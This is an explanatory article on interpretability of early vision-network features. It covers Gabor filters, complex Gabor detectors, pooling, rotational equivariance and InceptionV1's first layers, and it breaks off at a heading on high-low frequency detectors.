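# Gabor filters, frequency detectors and rotational equivariance in vision network features

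## Vision networks, spatial frequency and groups of transformations

An image-recognition network is a program that predicts what a picture contains from its pixels. It works in layers, each computed from the one before. Late layers contain units that respond to dog heads or cars, while units in the early layers respond to simpler patterns, such as an edge at a certain tilt, an arc, or a border between fine texture and blur. Researchers who study these early units take terms from signal processing, such as Gabor filter (a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its rim) and high-low frequency detector. They also use group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, to describe how a dozen units can detect the same pattern, each at a different angle.

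Both vocabularies help describe the many early features that have no everyday name. "Dog head" is a ready-made description, but somebody had to invent the phrase "fine texture on the left, smooth on the right", and Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) write in *Zoom In* that the units it describes confused them at first. A formula may be better than a phrase, since a few numbers fully specify a Gabor filter. A transformation rule may also be better, since it lets us describe one unit and then say that the others are the same unit rotated by given angles. How accurate such descriptions are, and how much they shorten the account of a network, depends on some definitions.

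### Filters, weights and neurons

A network receives a grey image as a grid of brightness values. A convolutional layer slides a filter, which is a small grid of numbers called weights, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel underneath and adds up the products.

A 3×3 filter in which every row is −1, 0, 1 slides across an image six pixels wide in which every row is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The left half of the image is dark and the right half is bright. The filter fits at four horizontal positions. The weighted sum is 0 over the dark part. At the two positions that straddle the edge, each row of the filter contributes 1, so the sum is 3. The sum is 0 over the bright part because the negative and positive weights cancel. The output row is therefore 0, 3, 3, 0.

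The layer then adds a constant called the bias, here −1, which gives −1, 2, 2, −1. Next it applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and gives 0, 2, 2, 0. If the dark and bright halves of the image change places, the sums become 0, −3, −3, 0 and the ReLU outputs only zeros, so this filter detects a vertical edge only when the dark side is on the left.

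In deeper layers the input is a stack of grids, one for each filter of the previous layer, and a filter has a separate patch of weights for every grid. Activity at a given spot in the earlier layer excites the later unit if the corresponding weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training adjusts the weights over many passes through a large set of labelled photographs until the network's predictions improve.

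In most work on early vision, "neuron" means one learned filter applied at every position of the image, also called a channel. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Often one neuron represents one feature, but a network can also spread features over overlapping combinations of neurons, which is called superposition. The receptive field of a neuron is the region of the image that can affect its output at one position. It is 3×3 pixels for the toy filter and grows with depth, because later filters combine outputs that each already depend on a patch of the image.

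### InceptionV1

Much of the detailed evidence about early features comes from a single network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Researchers at Google built it for the 2014 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network's first five layers contain 1,056 neurons.

| Layer | Neurons | Filter size | Positions per neuron | Widest receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
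| conv2d0 | 64 | 7×7 | 112×112 | 7 pixels |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 1×1 | 56×56 | 11 pixels |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3×3 | 56×56 | 19 pixels |
| mixed3a | 256 | up to 5×5 | 28×28 | 59 pixels |
| mixed3b | 480 | up to 5×5 | 28×28 | 91 pixels |

The grids shrink because the first layer moves its filter two pixels at a time (a stride of 2) and because the network later applies max pooling twice, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The two "mixed" layers split into parallel branches with different filter sizes. Conv2d0 consists mostly of edge and colour-contrast filters. Detectors for short lines and tiny curves appear in conv2d2, and detectors for object boundaries appear by mixed3b.

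These layers are a convenient place to start because they sit close to the pixels, so the chain of weights behind any neuron is short, and one person can look at every neuron in them. The Circuits thread, a series of articles from 2020 and 2021 that began with *Zoom In*, set out to do roughly this. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls the thread the original project of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. Later researchers have returned to the same network partly because they can compare their results with so much earlier work. Gorton re-examined the same five layers, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) deals with the branches, and *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) returns to the curve-detecting neurons. Such comparisons require exactly the same model, and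 Gorton found that a widely used copy contained small errors in one normalisation step that significantly changed the network's behaviour.

These findings are limited because they come from a single network, InceptionV1. It dates from 2014, before some now-standard training techniques, and its first-layer filters are messier than those of newer networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues show curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in three other architectures (AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50) and mention finding some low-level features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They call this evidence anecdotal because they had not compared the features systematically.

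### Probing a neuron

The weights of a first-layer filter form a small image that is easy to inspect. Weights several layers in are much harder to interpret, so researchers also study neurons by examining which inputs activate them.

Feature visualization produces an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The method described in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts from random noise. A computer works out how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces images full of high-frequency noise that strongly activate the neuron but never occur in photographs. Researchers therefore penalise such noise, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step so that only patterns that activate the neuron despite these changes remain. The method's advantage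 is that whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the activation, whereas an object in a photograph may only accompany the real cause.

Optimizing an image to activate a neuron produces only one extreme example of what the neuron responds to. For a neuron in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, the result looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once, adding a term that rewards differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be a better description of what activates the neuron. Photographs that activated it confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

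Those photographs are dataset examples, which are real images, usually from the training set, shown with the activation each one causes. A neuron can respond strongly to one thing and weakly to something quite different, so Gorton drew images at random from ten equal intervals between zero and a feature's maximum activation rather than looking only at the strongest examples. Even a good sample can mislead. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Curve Detectors* that many of the images that most strongly activate one curve-detecting neuron are photographs of clocks, so someone who saw only the photographs could reasonably guess that the neuron detects clocks.

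A third method settles such questions by drawing simple shapes, changing one property at a time, and recording the response. A plot of the response against that property is a tuning curve. For the toy filter, turning the edge image clockwise by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives peak responses of 2, 0, 0 and 0, which is a very coarse tuning curve for orientation. Plotting several neurons on the same axes gives a joint tuning curve, which shows whether one neuron starts responding where another stops. Neuroscientists used this method long before anyone applied it to artificial networks, and their stimuli are sometimes reused. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* describes an experiment that presented units of an artificial network with 362 shapes originally designed for recording from cells in the visual cortex. Drawn stimuli give exact control, but they test only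 the variations that the experimenter thought of. Photographs cover unexpected cases, so careful studies use both.

### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is the rate at which a pattern repeats across an image. In a 224-pixel-wide photograph of a fence with 28 pale slats and 28 dark gaps, the light-dark pattern repeats 28 times, or once every 8 pixels. If the photographer steps back until 56 slats fit into the frame, the frequency doubles. The highest frequency a pixel grid can represent is one repetition every two pixels, with light and dark columns alternating.

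The simplest pattern with a single spatial frequency is a sinusoidal grating, a set of stripes whose brightness rises and falls like a sine wave. Besides its frequency, a grating has an orientation, a contrast, and a phase, which specifies where the bright stripes fall. Any image is a sum of such gratings, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each the image contains. Sharp edges and fine detail require high frequencies, while broad shading needs only low ones. Most of the content of natural photographs is at low frequencies.

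The idea also applies to individual regions of a picture. In a portrait of a dog against an out-of-focus lawn, the fur is rich in high frequencies and the lawn has almost none. The local frequency content therefore changes at the dog's outline, even if the fur and grass are equally bright.

### Groups, orbits and stabilizers

In the nineteenth century, Felix Klein proposed treating geometry as the study of symmetries and what they leave unchanged. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025) trace the modern use of symmetry in network design back to him in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*. The central object is a group, which is a set of transformations where applying any two in succession gives a member of the set, and each can be undone by a member of the set. Every group includes the transformation that changes nothing.

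Clockwise rotations of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. Two 90-degree rotations make a 180-degree rotation, and a 270-degree rotation undoes a 90-degree one. These four rotations are exact on a pixel grid because every pixel lands on a grid point. A 22.5-degree rotation leaves most pixels between grid points, so the computer has to interpolate, and statements about finer rotations like this are slightly approximate.

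A group acts on a set when each transformation *g* in the group turns each element *x* of the set into an element of the same set, written *gx*. Doing nothing must leave *x* unchanged, and applying *h* and then *g* must give the same result as applying the combined transformation *gh*. The same group can act on different sets. The group of quarter-turns acts on images by moving pixels and on filters by moving weights. It can also act on lists of four numbers, with each quarter-turn moving every number one place along and the last one to the front.

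The orbit of a thing is everything that the group can turn it into. Its stabilizer is the set of transformations that leave it exactly as it was. Three small filters show how the two are related:

| Filter | Stabilizer | Size of orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Edge: every row −1, 0, 1 | no turn | 4 |
| Stripe: every row −1, 2, −1 | no turn, half-turn | 2 |
| Spot: 8 in the centre, −1 all round | all four turns | 1 |

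A half-turn swaps the two sides of the edge filter, which turns it into the filter for a dark right side, but leaves the stripe filter unchanged. In each row of the table, the size of the stabilizer times the size of the orbit equals the size of the group, which is 4 here. The same rule holds for every finite group. The number of distinct rotated copies of a pattern therefore depends on the pattern's own symmetry as well as on the rotations available.

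### Equivariance and invariance

Let *f* be a function that takes an image *x* and returns a list of responses. The function is invariant to a transformation *g* if transforming the image leaves the responses unchanged, so that *f*(*gx*) = *f*(*x*). It is equivariant if transforming the image changes the responses in a corresponding, predictable way, so that *f*(*gx*) = *g f*(*x*). On the right-hand side, *g* acts on responses rather than pixels, so it may be a quite different operation. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) gives the two operations separate symbols for this reason. Invariance is the special case in which the operation on the responses leaves them unchanged.

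Suppose a layer contains all four filters in the orbit of the edge filter, each with a bias of −1, and let *f* list the peak response of each. For the image with its dark side on the left, *f* gives (2, 0, 0, 0). Turning the image clockwise, so that the dark side is on top, changes the output to (0, 2, 0, 0). The rotation shifts the list by one place, so *f* is equivariant. The maximum of the list is 2 in both cases, so it is invariant and shows that there is an edge but not its direction.

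The discarded orientation information can matter, because a later layer that assembles a face or a digit needs the relative orientations of the parts. Cohen and Welling tested this on randomly rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 5.03 percent of them. A network that applied each filter in four rotations and took the maximum over them after every layer misclassified 3.21 percent. Keeping the orientations separate until after the last convolution reduced the error to 2.28 percent.

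### What convolution already provides

Convolution is equivariant to translation (shifting the image). In the toy example, moving the edge one pixel to the right makes each row read 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The output after the ReLU changes from 0, 2, 2, 0 to 0, 0, 2, 2, which is the same response shifted one place to the right.

Shifting the image shifts a filter's output by the same amount. If *I*(*y*) is the brightness at position *y* and *w* is the filter, the output at position *p* is the sum over all *y* of *I*(*y*) *w*(*y* − *p*). Shifting the image by *t* replaces *I*(*y*) with *I*(*y* − *t*). Renaming *y* − *t* as *y* turns the sum into that of *I*(*y*) *w*(*y* − (*p* − *t*)), which is the old output at position *p* − *t*. Bias and ReLU preserve this equivariance because they act the same way at every position. In practice, it does not hold exactly near the border, where a shift pushes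 part of the pattern out of the picture, and a layer that skips positions is exactly equivariant only to shifts that are multiples of its step. In mixed3a and mixed3b that step is 8 pixels of the original image.

Convolution greatly reduces the number of separate features to study. For one image, the first five layers of InceptionV1 produce about 2.2 million numbers from only 1,056 filters. A single neuron in conv2d0 represents 12,544 shifted copies of the same detector. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) count this among their biggest advantages over neuroscientists, who must deal with tens of thousands of translated copies of a feature as separate cells. Artificial networks without convolution have the same problem. In a fully connected network, each first-layer unit has its own weight for every pixel, and the layer learns Gabor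 filters repeatedly at different positions, orientations and scales.

Convolution applies a filter at every position, but not at every orientation or scale. The toy edge filter gives no response to an image turned by 90 degrees, because each of its rows then covers three equal pixels and sums to zero. Cohen and Welling show that filtering a rotated image gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter turned the opposite way and then rotating the output. A network that learns rotated copies of a filter therefore has a stack of outputs that is equivariant as a whole, although no single output is. An ordinary architecture does not force a network to learn these copies. Training would have to arrive at each one separately, and the copies might not match. Olah and colleagues report that InceptionV1 does learn such copies, at least approximately, and that some of the resulting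 families are missing a copy.

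## Gabor filters and complex Gabor detectors in the first layers

The first layer of InceptionV1 contains rotated copies of the same filter, and many of its filters resemble Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a sinusoidal grating multiplied by a Gaussian window, a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 at the edges.

### The formula

If *x* and *y* are distances in pixels from the centre of the filter, the weight at that point is

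*g*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x*′² + γ²*y*′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2π*x*′/λ + ψ)

where *x*′ = *x* cos θ + *y* sin θ and *y*′ = −*x* sin θ + *y* cos θ.

The exponential is the window and the cosine is the grating. The coordinate *x*′ runs across the stripes and *y*′ along them. Mély and Serre's *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex* uses the same five parameters to describe cells in the brain.

| Parameter | What it sets | Effect |
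|---|---|---|
| λ, wavelength | distance from one bright stripe to the next | a smaller λ gives finer stripes |
| θ, orientation | direction in which the brightness changes | θ = 0 gives vertical stripes |
| ψ, phase | where the stripes fall inside the window | 0° puts a bright stripe in the centre, −90° puts a dark-to-bright edge there |
| σ, width | size of the window | a larger σ shows more stripes |
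| γ, aspect ratio | shape of the window | below 1, the window is longer along the stripes |

A Gabor filter with λ = 6, σ = 2, γ = 1 and θ = 0 can be sampled on a 7×7 grid, the size of InceptionV1's first-layer filters. Setting ψ = −90° turns the cosine into a sine, and the weights in the middle row are then 0, −0.53, −0.76, 0, 0.76, 0.53, 0. The rows one, two and three steps from the middle have the same weights multiplied by 0.88, 0.61 and 0.32.

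When the filter is placed on a vertical edge, with brightness 0 up to the centre column and 1 to the right of it, the middle row contributes 0.76 + 0.53 = 1.29. The multipliers of all seven rows add up to 4.63, so the total response is 1.29 × 4.63, or about 6.0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the response drops to 2.4, and after another pixel it is 0. With the edge in the original position but the dark and bright sides swapped, the response is −6.0. A uniform patch gives 0.

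Rotating the filter by an angle α replaces θ with θ + α and leaves the other four parameters unchanged. The rotated filter's weight at each point is the weight the original had at that point turned back by α. Turning a point back by α and measuring its position along an axis at angle θ gives the same number as measuring the unturned point along an axis at θ + α. At θ = 90°, the example's profile runs down the columns, so its response to the vertical edge is 0 and its response to an edge also turned by 90° is 6.0. At θ = 180°, every weight in the example changes sign, as it would if 180° were added to ψ.

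The window controls how selective the filter is for orientation. For a round window (γ = 1), tilting a grating by an angle δ away from the filter's orientation multiplies the response by about exp(−2(2πσ/λ)² sin²(δ/2)). In the example, a tilt of 30 degrees leaves 56 percent of the response, or 10 percent if the window is twice as wide. A filter with a wider window therefore measures orientation and spatial frequency more precisely, but the position of the stripes less precisely.

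### From communication theory to AlexNet

In 1946, the physicist Dennis Gabor studied the trade-off between locating a signal precisely in time and in frequency, for sound and telephone signals. A pure tone has one exact frequency but no beginning or end, while a click happens at an exact moment but contains all frequencies. Gabor showed that a signal's spread in time multiplied by its spread in frequency cannot fall below a fixed limit, and that a sinusoid in a Gaussian window reaches this limit. He proposed using these windowed sinusoids as the building blocks for any signal.

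Vision researchers first used the formula to describe simple cells in the visual cortex. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that these cells respond to bars and edges at one orientation and one position. Experimenters can treat such a cell as a linear filter and estimate its weights by showing the animal random patterns and recording which ones make the cell fire. In the 1980s John Daugman extended Gabor's limit to two dimensions, where it applies jointly to position, spatial frequency and orientation. He also proposed the two-dimensional Gabor function as a model of simple cells. J. P. Jones and L. A. Palmer fitted this function to recordings from the cat's visual cortex in 1987 and found that it described most of the cells well.

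In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field offered a reason beyond mathematical economy for a visual system to contain such filters, when they obtained similar ones from photographs alone. The same pattern appeared in 2012 in AlexNet, the convolutional network that won that year's ImageNet competition. Its designers trained it to name objects and did not specify any filter shapes, yet its 11×11 first-layer filters included many striped patches at different angles, along with blobs of colour.

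### Why sparse coding yields such filters

Olshausen and Field looked for a set of patterns that can describe any small piece of a photograph with only a few patterns in use at a time. This is called sparse coding. They wrote each image patch *I* as a weighted sum of patterns φ₁, φ₂ and so on, with coefficients *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and minimised

*E* = Σ (*I* − Σ *a*ᵢφᵢ)² + β Σ *S*(*a*ᵢ)

The first term sums the squared error over the patch's pixels, and the second penalises the coefficients. The function *S*, which can be the absolute value, gives a larger total for many small coefficients than for a few large ones with the same sum of squares. The constant β sets the balance between the terms. The algorithm finds the best coefficients for a batch of patches with the patterns fixed, adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, and repeats. Olshausen and Field trained 192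 patterns on 16×16-pixel patches of natural scenes. The patterns became localised, oriented and limited to a band of spatial frequencies, much like Gabor functions.

For example, suppose a row of eight pixels crosses an edge and reads 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Describing it pixel by pixel takes four nonzero coefficients. Describing it with sines and cosines that span the whole row takes five, because several frequencies have to cancel each other everywhere except at the step. Describing it with a collection that contains a uniform row and a step at each possible position takes two. The collection has to be large, but describing any one row takes only a few of its elements.

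In two dimensions, the same reasoning favours elongated, oriented patterns. One such pattern covers a stretch of contour that would otherwise take a round spot for every point along it. The pattern must also be fairly short, because contours bend and end. Smooth areas of sky or wall need hardly any patterns, so most coefficients are zero most of the time.

The penalty on the number of active patterns matters. Principal component analysis, which minimises the average squared error for a given number of patterns, produces gratings that fill the whole patch. Average correlations between pixels depend on the distance between them and hardly at all on their position, so they don't favour localised patterns. Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski reported in 1997 that a different objective, making the filters' outputs as statistically independent as possible, also produces edge filters from natural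 scenes.

This accounts for Gabor-like filters as an efficient code for photographs, but AlexNet and InceptionV1 have no sparsity term in their training objective. The explanation probably still applies in part, because the statistics of photographs are the same and a ReLU sets many outputs to zero. It is incomplete, because changing the training task or the architecture changes the filters. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) describes an AlexNet trained without human labels, on groupings of images that a clustering algorithm computed from the network's own outputs. On ordinary colour images, most of its first-layer filters captured only colour. Edge detectors appeared when the researchers first passed the images through a Sobel filter, which removes colour and emphasises edges. Jack Lindsey and colleagues found in 2019 that passing a network's early signals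 through a layer with few channels produces centre-surround filters there, which compare a spot with the area around it, much as cells in the retina do.

### The first layer of InceptionV1

The edge filters in conv2d0, InceptionV1's first layer, are Gabor filters. Every filter has a separate patch of weights for red, green and blue. A Gabor filter's three patches are similar, so the filter responds to differences in brightness. A colour-contrast unit responds to one hue on one side and roughly the opposite hue on the other.

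Other networks trained on photographs begin with the same two types. InceptionV1's filters are messier than most, but a later version of the network, from a Google code library called TF-Slim, has cleaner ones. Olah and colleagues think the likely cause is batch normalisation, which rescales the activity of each channel during training so that the error signal is less degraded when it reaches the early layers. The comparison suggests that the messiness comes from how Google trained the 2014 network, and that the stripes do not depend on that training method.

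The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs, where one filter is roughly −1 times the other. In the worked example, the filter outputs −6.0 for a bright-to-dark edge. The ReLU sets this value to zero, so a second filter with opposite weights is needed to detect that edge.

In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) measured how closely AlexNet's filters pair with their opposites. They scaled every filter to the same length and, for each one, found the filter in the same layer with the lowest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. Because choosing the lowest value gives slightly negative results even for random filters, they also ran the test on random filters for comparison. The first-layer similarities were clearly more negative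 than the random ones. The difference shrank from layer to layer and had mostly disappeared by the fifth.

They then tested the explanation by replacing the ReLU with a modified version, CReLU, which passes on both max(*c*, 0) and max(−*c*, 0) for each filter's response *c*, so that every filter automatically has an opposite. Networks trained with CReLU no longer learned opposite pairs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a CReLU network with half as many filters and half the parameters had an average error of 9.44 percent, against 10.20 percent for the ordinary network. This is good evidence that the pairs exist to make up for the negative responses the ReLU discards.

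Shang and colleagues also tried passing on only the absolute value |*c*|, which indicates an edge but not which side is dark. On CIFAR-10, the average error was 10.26 percent, no better than the ordinary network's. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the error was 37.24 percent, compared with 38.52 for the ordinary ReLU and 36.20 for CReLU with half the filters. Later layers apparently benefit from information about which side of an edge is dark, so a network would lose useful information if all its edge detectors discarded it.

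### Complex Gabor detectors

Some units in the next layer, conv2d1, respond to edges and stripes of roughly one orientation, whichever side is dark, and tolerate small changes in position. They are called complex Gabor detectors, after the complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel described alongside simple cells. Conv2d1 is a 1×1 convolution, so each of its units computes a weighted sum of the conv2d0 channels at one position. A complex Gabor detector has positive weights for several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including pairs with light and dark swapped.

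A grating makes the arithmetic simple. Suppose it has the filter's own orientation and wavelength, and let φ be how far it has moved from the position that suits the filter best, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. The filter's response *c* is then proportional to cos φ. After the ReLU, the filter is silent for half of all positions. Adding the opposite filter gives

ReLU(*c*) + ReLU(−*c*) = |*c*|

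since one of the two terms is always zero. Swapping dark and bright, which moves φ by 180 degrees, now makes no difference. But the sum is still zero at φ = 90°, where the filter's positive and negative stripes each cover as much bright as dark.

A second opposite pair, with its stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle, fills that gap. Its responses are proportional to sin φ and −sin φ, and the four rectified responses sum to |cos φ| + |sin φ|.

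| Position φ | One filter | Opposite pair | Four phases | Energy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 22.5° | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.31 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 135° | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 180° | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

With four phases, the response never falls to zero but varies between 1 and 1.41. Using eight evenly spaced phases reduces the variation to 8 percent.

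The last column shows the energy model, the classical account of complex cells. It squares the responses of two filters a quarter-cycle apart and adds them. Because cos² φ + sin² φ = 1, the sum is the same for every φ. Mély and Serre explain that the result measures the local amplitude of the image at the filters' orientation and frequency. Some versions take the square root of the sum. InceptionV1 has no squaring step here, so its weights and ReLUs can only approximate the energy model.

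For the energy to stay exactly the same at every position, the input must also be a grating. On a photograph, the energy changes as the filter moves on and off a piece of texture or an edge. But it changes slowly, at the scale of the window, whereas the response of a single filter can swing from positive to negative within half a wavelength.

This tolerance is easy to miss when feature visualization produces only one image, since that image will show stripes in one phase. *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, 2018) uses simple and complex cells to explain why it helps to optimise several different images together. For a complex cell, the images should show the same stripes in several positions.

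### What max pooling contributes

The four-phase sum leaves out the 3×3 max pooling between conv2d0 and conv2d1. Because conv2d0 has a stride of 2, each pooling block compares one filter's responses at offsets of −2, 0 and 2 pixels horizontally and vertically.

Moving a filter by two pixels changes φ by 2/λ of a cycle. For a vertical-stripe filter with λ = 6 this is 120 degrees, so the three horizontal offsets divide the cycle evenly. One of them is always within 60 degrees of the best position, and the pooled response of a single filter never falls below cos 60°, or half its maximum. Other wavelengths do less well:

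| Wavelength | One filter, pooled | Opposite pair, pooled and added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 6 pixels | 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1.73 |
| 8 pixels | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |

At a wavelength of 6 pixels, one pair of opposite-phase filters with pooling gives a steadier response than four phases without pooling. At 4 pixels, pooling adds nothing to the pair, because each step between pooled positions is exactly half a cycle and duplicates the opposite filter's response. Pooling helps more when the stripes are tilted. At 45 degrees, the nine positions in the block fall at five different points of the cycle, and a single filter with a 4-pixel wavelength keeps at least 61 percent of its maximum response. InceptionV1 therefore does not need four phases for every complex Gabor detector, although how much pooling helps depends on wavelength and orientation.

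*On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (Leterme, Polisano and colleagues, 2022) compares the maximum of a Gabor filter's response over a pooling window with the modulus of a complex Gabor filter, which is the square root of the energy. For continuous images, the two nearly agree if the window reaches at least half a wavelength to either side but is small compared with the filter's Gaussian envelope. The window then includes a crest of the response, and the crest's height is the modulus. By the paper's way of measuring a 3×3 block, InceptionV1's pooling reaches 3 pixels to either side, so the first condition holds for wavelengths up to 6 pixels.

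Real networks sample the response at only a few grid points, so they may miss its peak. Leterme and colleagues calculated the expected error for AlexNet's settings, a stride of 4 and 3×3 pooling. It is close to zero for most frequencies, except in a regular pattern of cases where the samples bunch together, as in the 4-pixel example. Their bound on the full error depends on a conjecture they did not prove. In experiments with fixed Gabor-like filters, the pooled output was most stable under small image shifts where it stayed closest to the modulus, as expected from the theory.

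The same group then built networks that use the complex modulus, the exact complex-cell operation that max pooling approximates. In *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (Leterme, Polisano and colleagues, 2022), half of AlexNet's 64 first-layer filters have fixed Gabor-like shapes, and one version of the network replaces max pooling with the modulus for those channels. After training on ImageNet, the max pooling version misclassified 44.9 percent of test images and the modulus version 44.3 percent. The modulus version's predictions also changed about 13 percent less often when the image shifted by a few pixels.

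Between these layers, InceptionV1 also divides each pooled value by a quantity that grows with the activity of neighbouring channels at the same position, so a strong edge does not raise the output in proportion to its contrast. Mély and Serre describe a similar operation in the visual cortex, called divisive normalisation, which neuroscientists first proposed to explain how cells there respond to contrast.

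### How well the formula fits learned filters

People use "Gabor filter" loosely for any striped patch, so a learned filter with that name may not follow the formula closely. The wavelet experiment is one test of whether the difference matters. An ordinary AlexNet, which learned all 64 of its first-layer filters, had an error of 45.3 percent, compared with 44.9 percent for the network with 32 of them fixed. In ResNet-34, a deeper network, fixing 24 of the 64 filters lowered the error from 27.6 to 27.4 percent. So the differences between learned and ideal stripes do not seem to help these networks classify images. But Leterme and colleagues chose the number of fixed filters after looking at trained networks, and they left the remaining filters, including colour filters, free to learn any shape.

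Other formulas produce nearly the same patterns as the Gabor formula, so performance in such a test does not single it out. The main alternative is the Gaussian derivative. The first derivative of a Gaussian along *x* is proportional to −*x* exp(−*x*²/2σ²), which has one positive and one negative lobe and so detects edges. The second derivative has a central stripe with a stripe of opposite sign on either side. Mély and Serre note that Gaussian derivatives also fit the cells of the visual cortex extremely well. Gaussian derivatives have the advantage that their weights sum to zero, so they do not respond to uniform brightness, whereas a Gabor filter with ψ = 0 generally responds to it a little.

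Gabor filters and Gaussian derivatives are hard to tell apart on a small grid. A first Gaussian derivative with a width of about 1.1 pixels across the edge and 2 pixels along it has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the 7×7 Gabor filter from the worked example. If the Gabor's window is twice as wide, on a larger grid, more stripes appear and the best match with a first derivative drops to 0.83. The choice of formula therefore matters for filters with several stripes, but makes little difference for those with one dark and one bright band, like many in the first layer, because both formulas give almost the same weights.

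Newer networks allow a broader comparison because many use depthwise convolutions. A depthwise convolution has one patch of weights per channel, rather than one for every pairing of filter and input channel, and a 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels. All the spatial processing is therefore in a single set of small images, which are much easier to read than the weights of ordinary deep layers.

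Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected more than a million such patches and trained a small network to compress each one to a single number and reconstruct the patch from that number. The reconstructions fell into about ten types. Most resemble either a difference of Gaussians (a narrow bump minus a wide one, which responds to spots) or a derivative of that pattern. These types covered 97 percent of the patches in the tiny version of ConvNeXt V2, a 2023 network, but only 57 percent in another network, ConvMixer.

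The criterion was fairly loose. A patch counted if its cosine similarity to some reconstruction was above 0.7. By that standard, the wide Gabor filter and its best-matching derivative would be the same pattern, since their similarity is 0.83. One common type, shaped like a cross, has no agreed formula. It becomes more frequent in deeper layers and dominates the last one.

These results also do not describe the first layer. ConvNeXt first cuts the image into separate 4×4-pixel squares and applies learned filters to each one, and vision transformers do the same with larger squares. Babaiee and colleagues left this step out of their analysis because others had already found that it learns Gabor-like filters. The evidence for vision transformers is less direct. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced them in 2020, plotted the principal components of the first-layer filters, which look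 like gratings and smooth gradients. But localised stripes at many positions can have full-width gratings as their principal components, so the plot does not show whether the individual filters are Gabors.

Later studies tested the formulas for the depthwise layers by replacing the learned patches. Babaiee et al., in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, had argued that these patches stay general even in deep layers instead of specialising in particular kinds of object. Babaiee et al. (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, reduced them to eight patterns. They started from 50 candidates, fitted every learned patch as *a* times a candidate plus a constant *b*, and repeatedly dropped the candidate whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy held up until about eight were left.

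Replacing all 6,624 patches of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with versions of these eight, without retraining, reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 83.0 to 76.7 percent. In the largest model, which has 49,632 patches, accuracy fell from 86.3 to 82.8 percent. Using eight random patterns instead reduced both models' accuracy to about 0.1 percent, which is chance level. The drop of several points shows that the discarded detail contributes something in a network already adapted to it. Networks trained from the start with the eight patterns fixed reached more than 80 percent.

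In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) replaced the eight patterns with explicit formulas: a Gaussian bump, a sharpening filter that responds to a spot against its surroundings, and six first derivatives, four of them off-centre and very fine. A reduced ConvNeXt V2 Tiny using only these filters was almost as accurate as one with learned filters. Accuracy was higher when the width of each Gaussian was chosen to match the spread of the learned weights than when it was chosen to minimise the weight-by-weight error. A formula with a smaller weight-by-weight error is therefore not necessarily a better description of what a filter contributes to the network.

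All six derivatives are horizontal or vertical, but the 1×1 convolution that follows can combine them into an edge detector at any angle, as long as the channels it combines carry the same signal. This works because the slope of a Gaussian in any direction θ is cos θ times its horizontal slope plus sin θ times its vertical slope. Combining derivatives of several orders gives more shapes. *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (2026) describes networks that can only learn mixtures of this kind. Some of their filters look like plain derivatives or spot detectors, but many have far more varied shapes.

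## High-low frequency detectors

Simple and complex Gabor detectors respond to changes in brightness. Two layers later, in mixed3a, InceptionV1 has fifteen neurons that respond to a change in spatial frequency. Each is most active when one side of its receptive field contains fine texture and the other contains coarse texture or a smooth surface.

Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) write in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that they would not have predicted these neurons. Curve detectors surprised nobody, since neuroscientists had already found similar cells in animals and it is easy to imagine how a network could build a curve from short edges. One worry about studying neurons one at a time is that researchers might only understand features they already have in mind. These fifteen neurons are a counterexample if the description of them is correct.

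### What the neurons respond to

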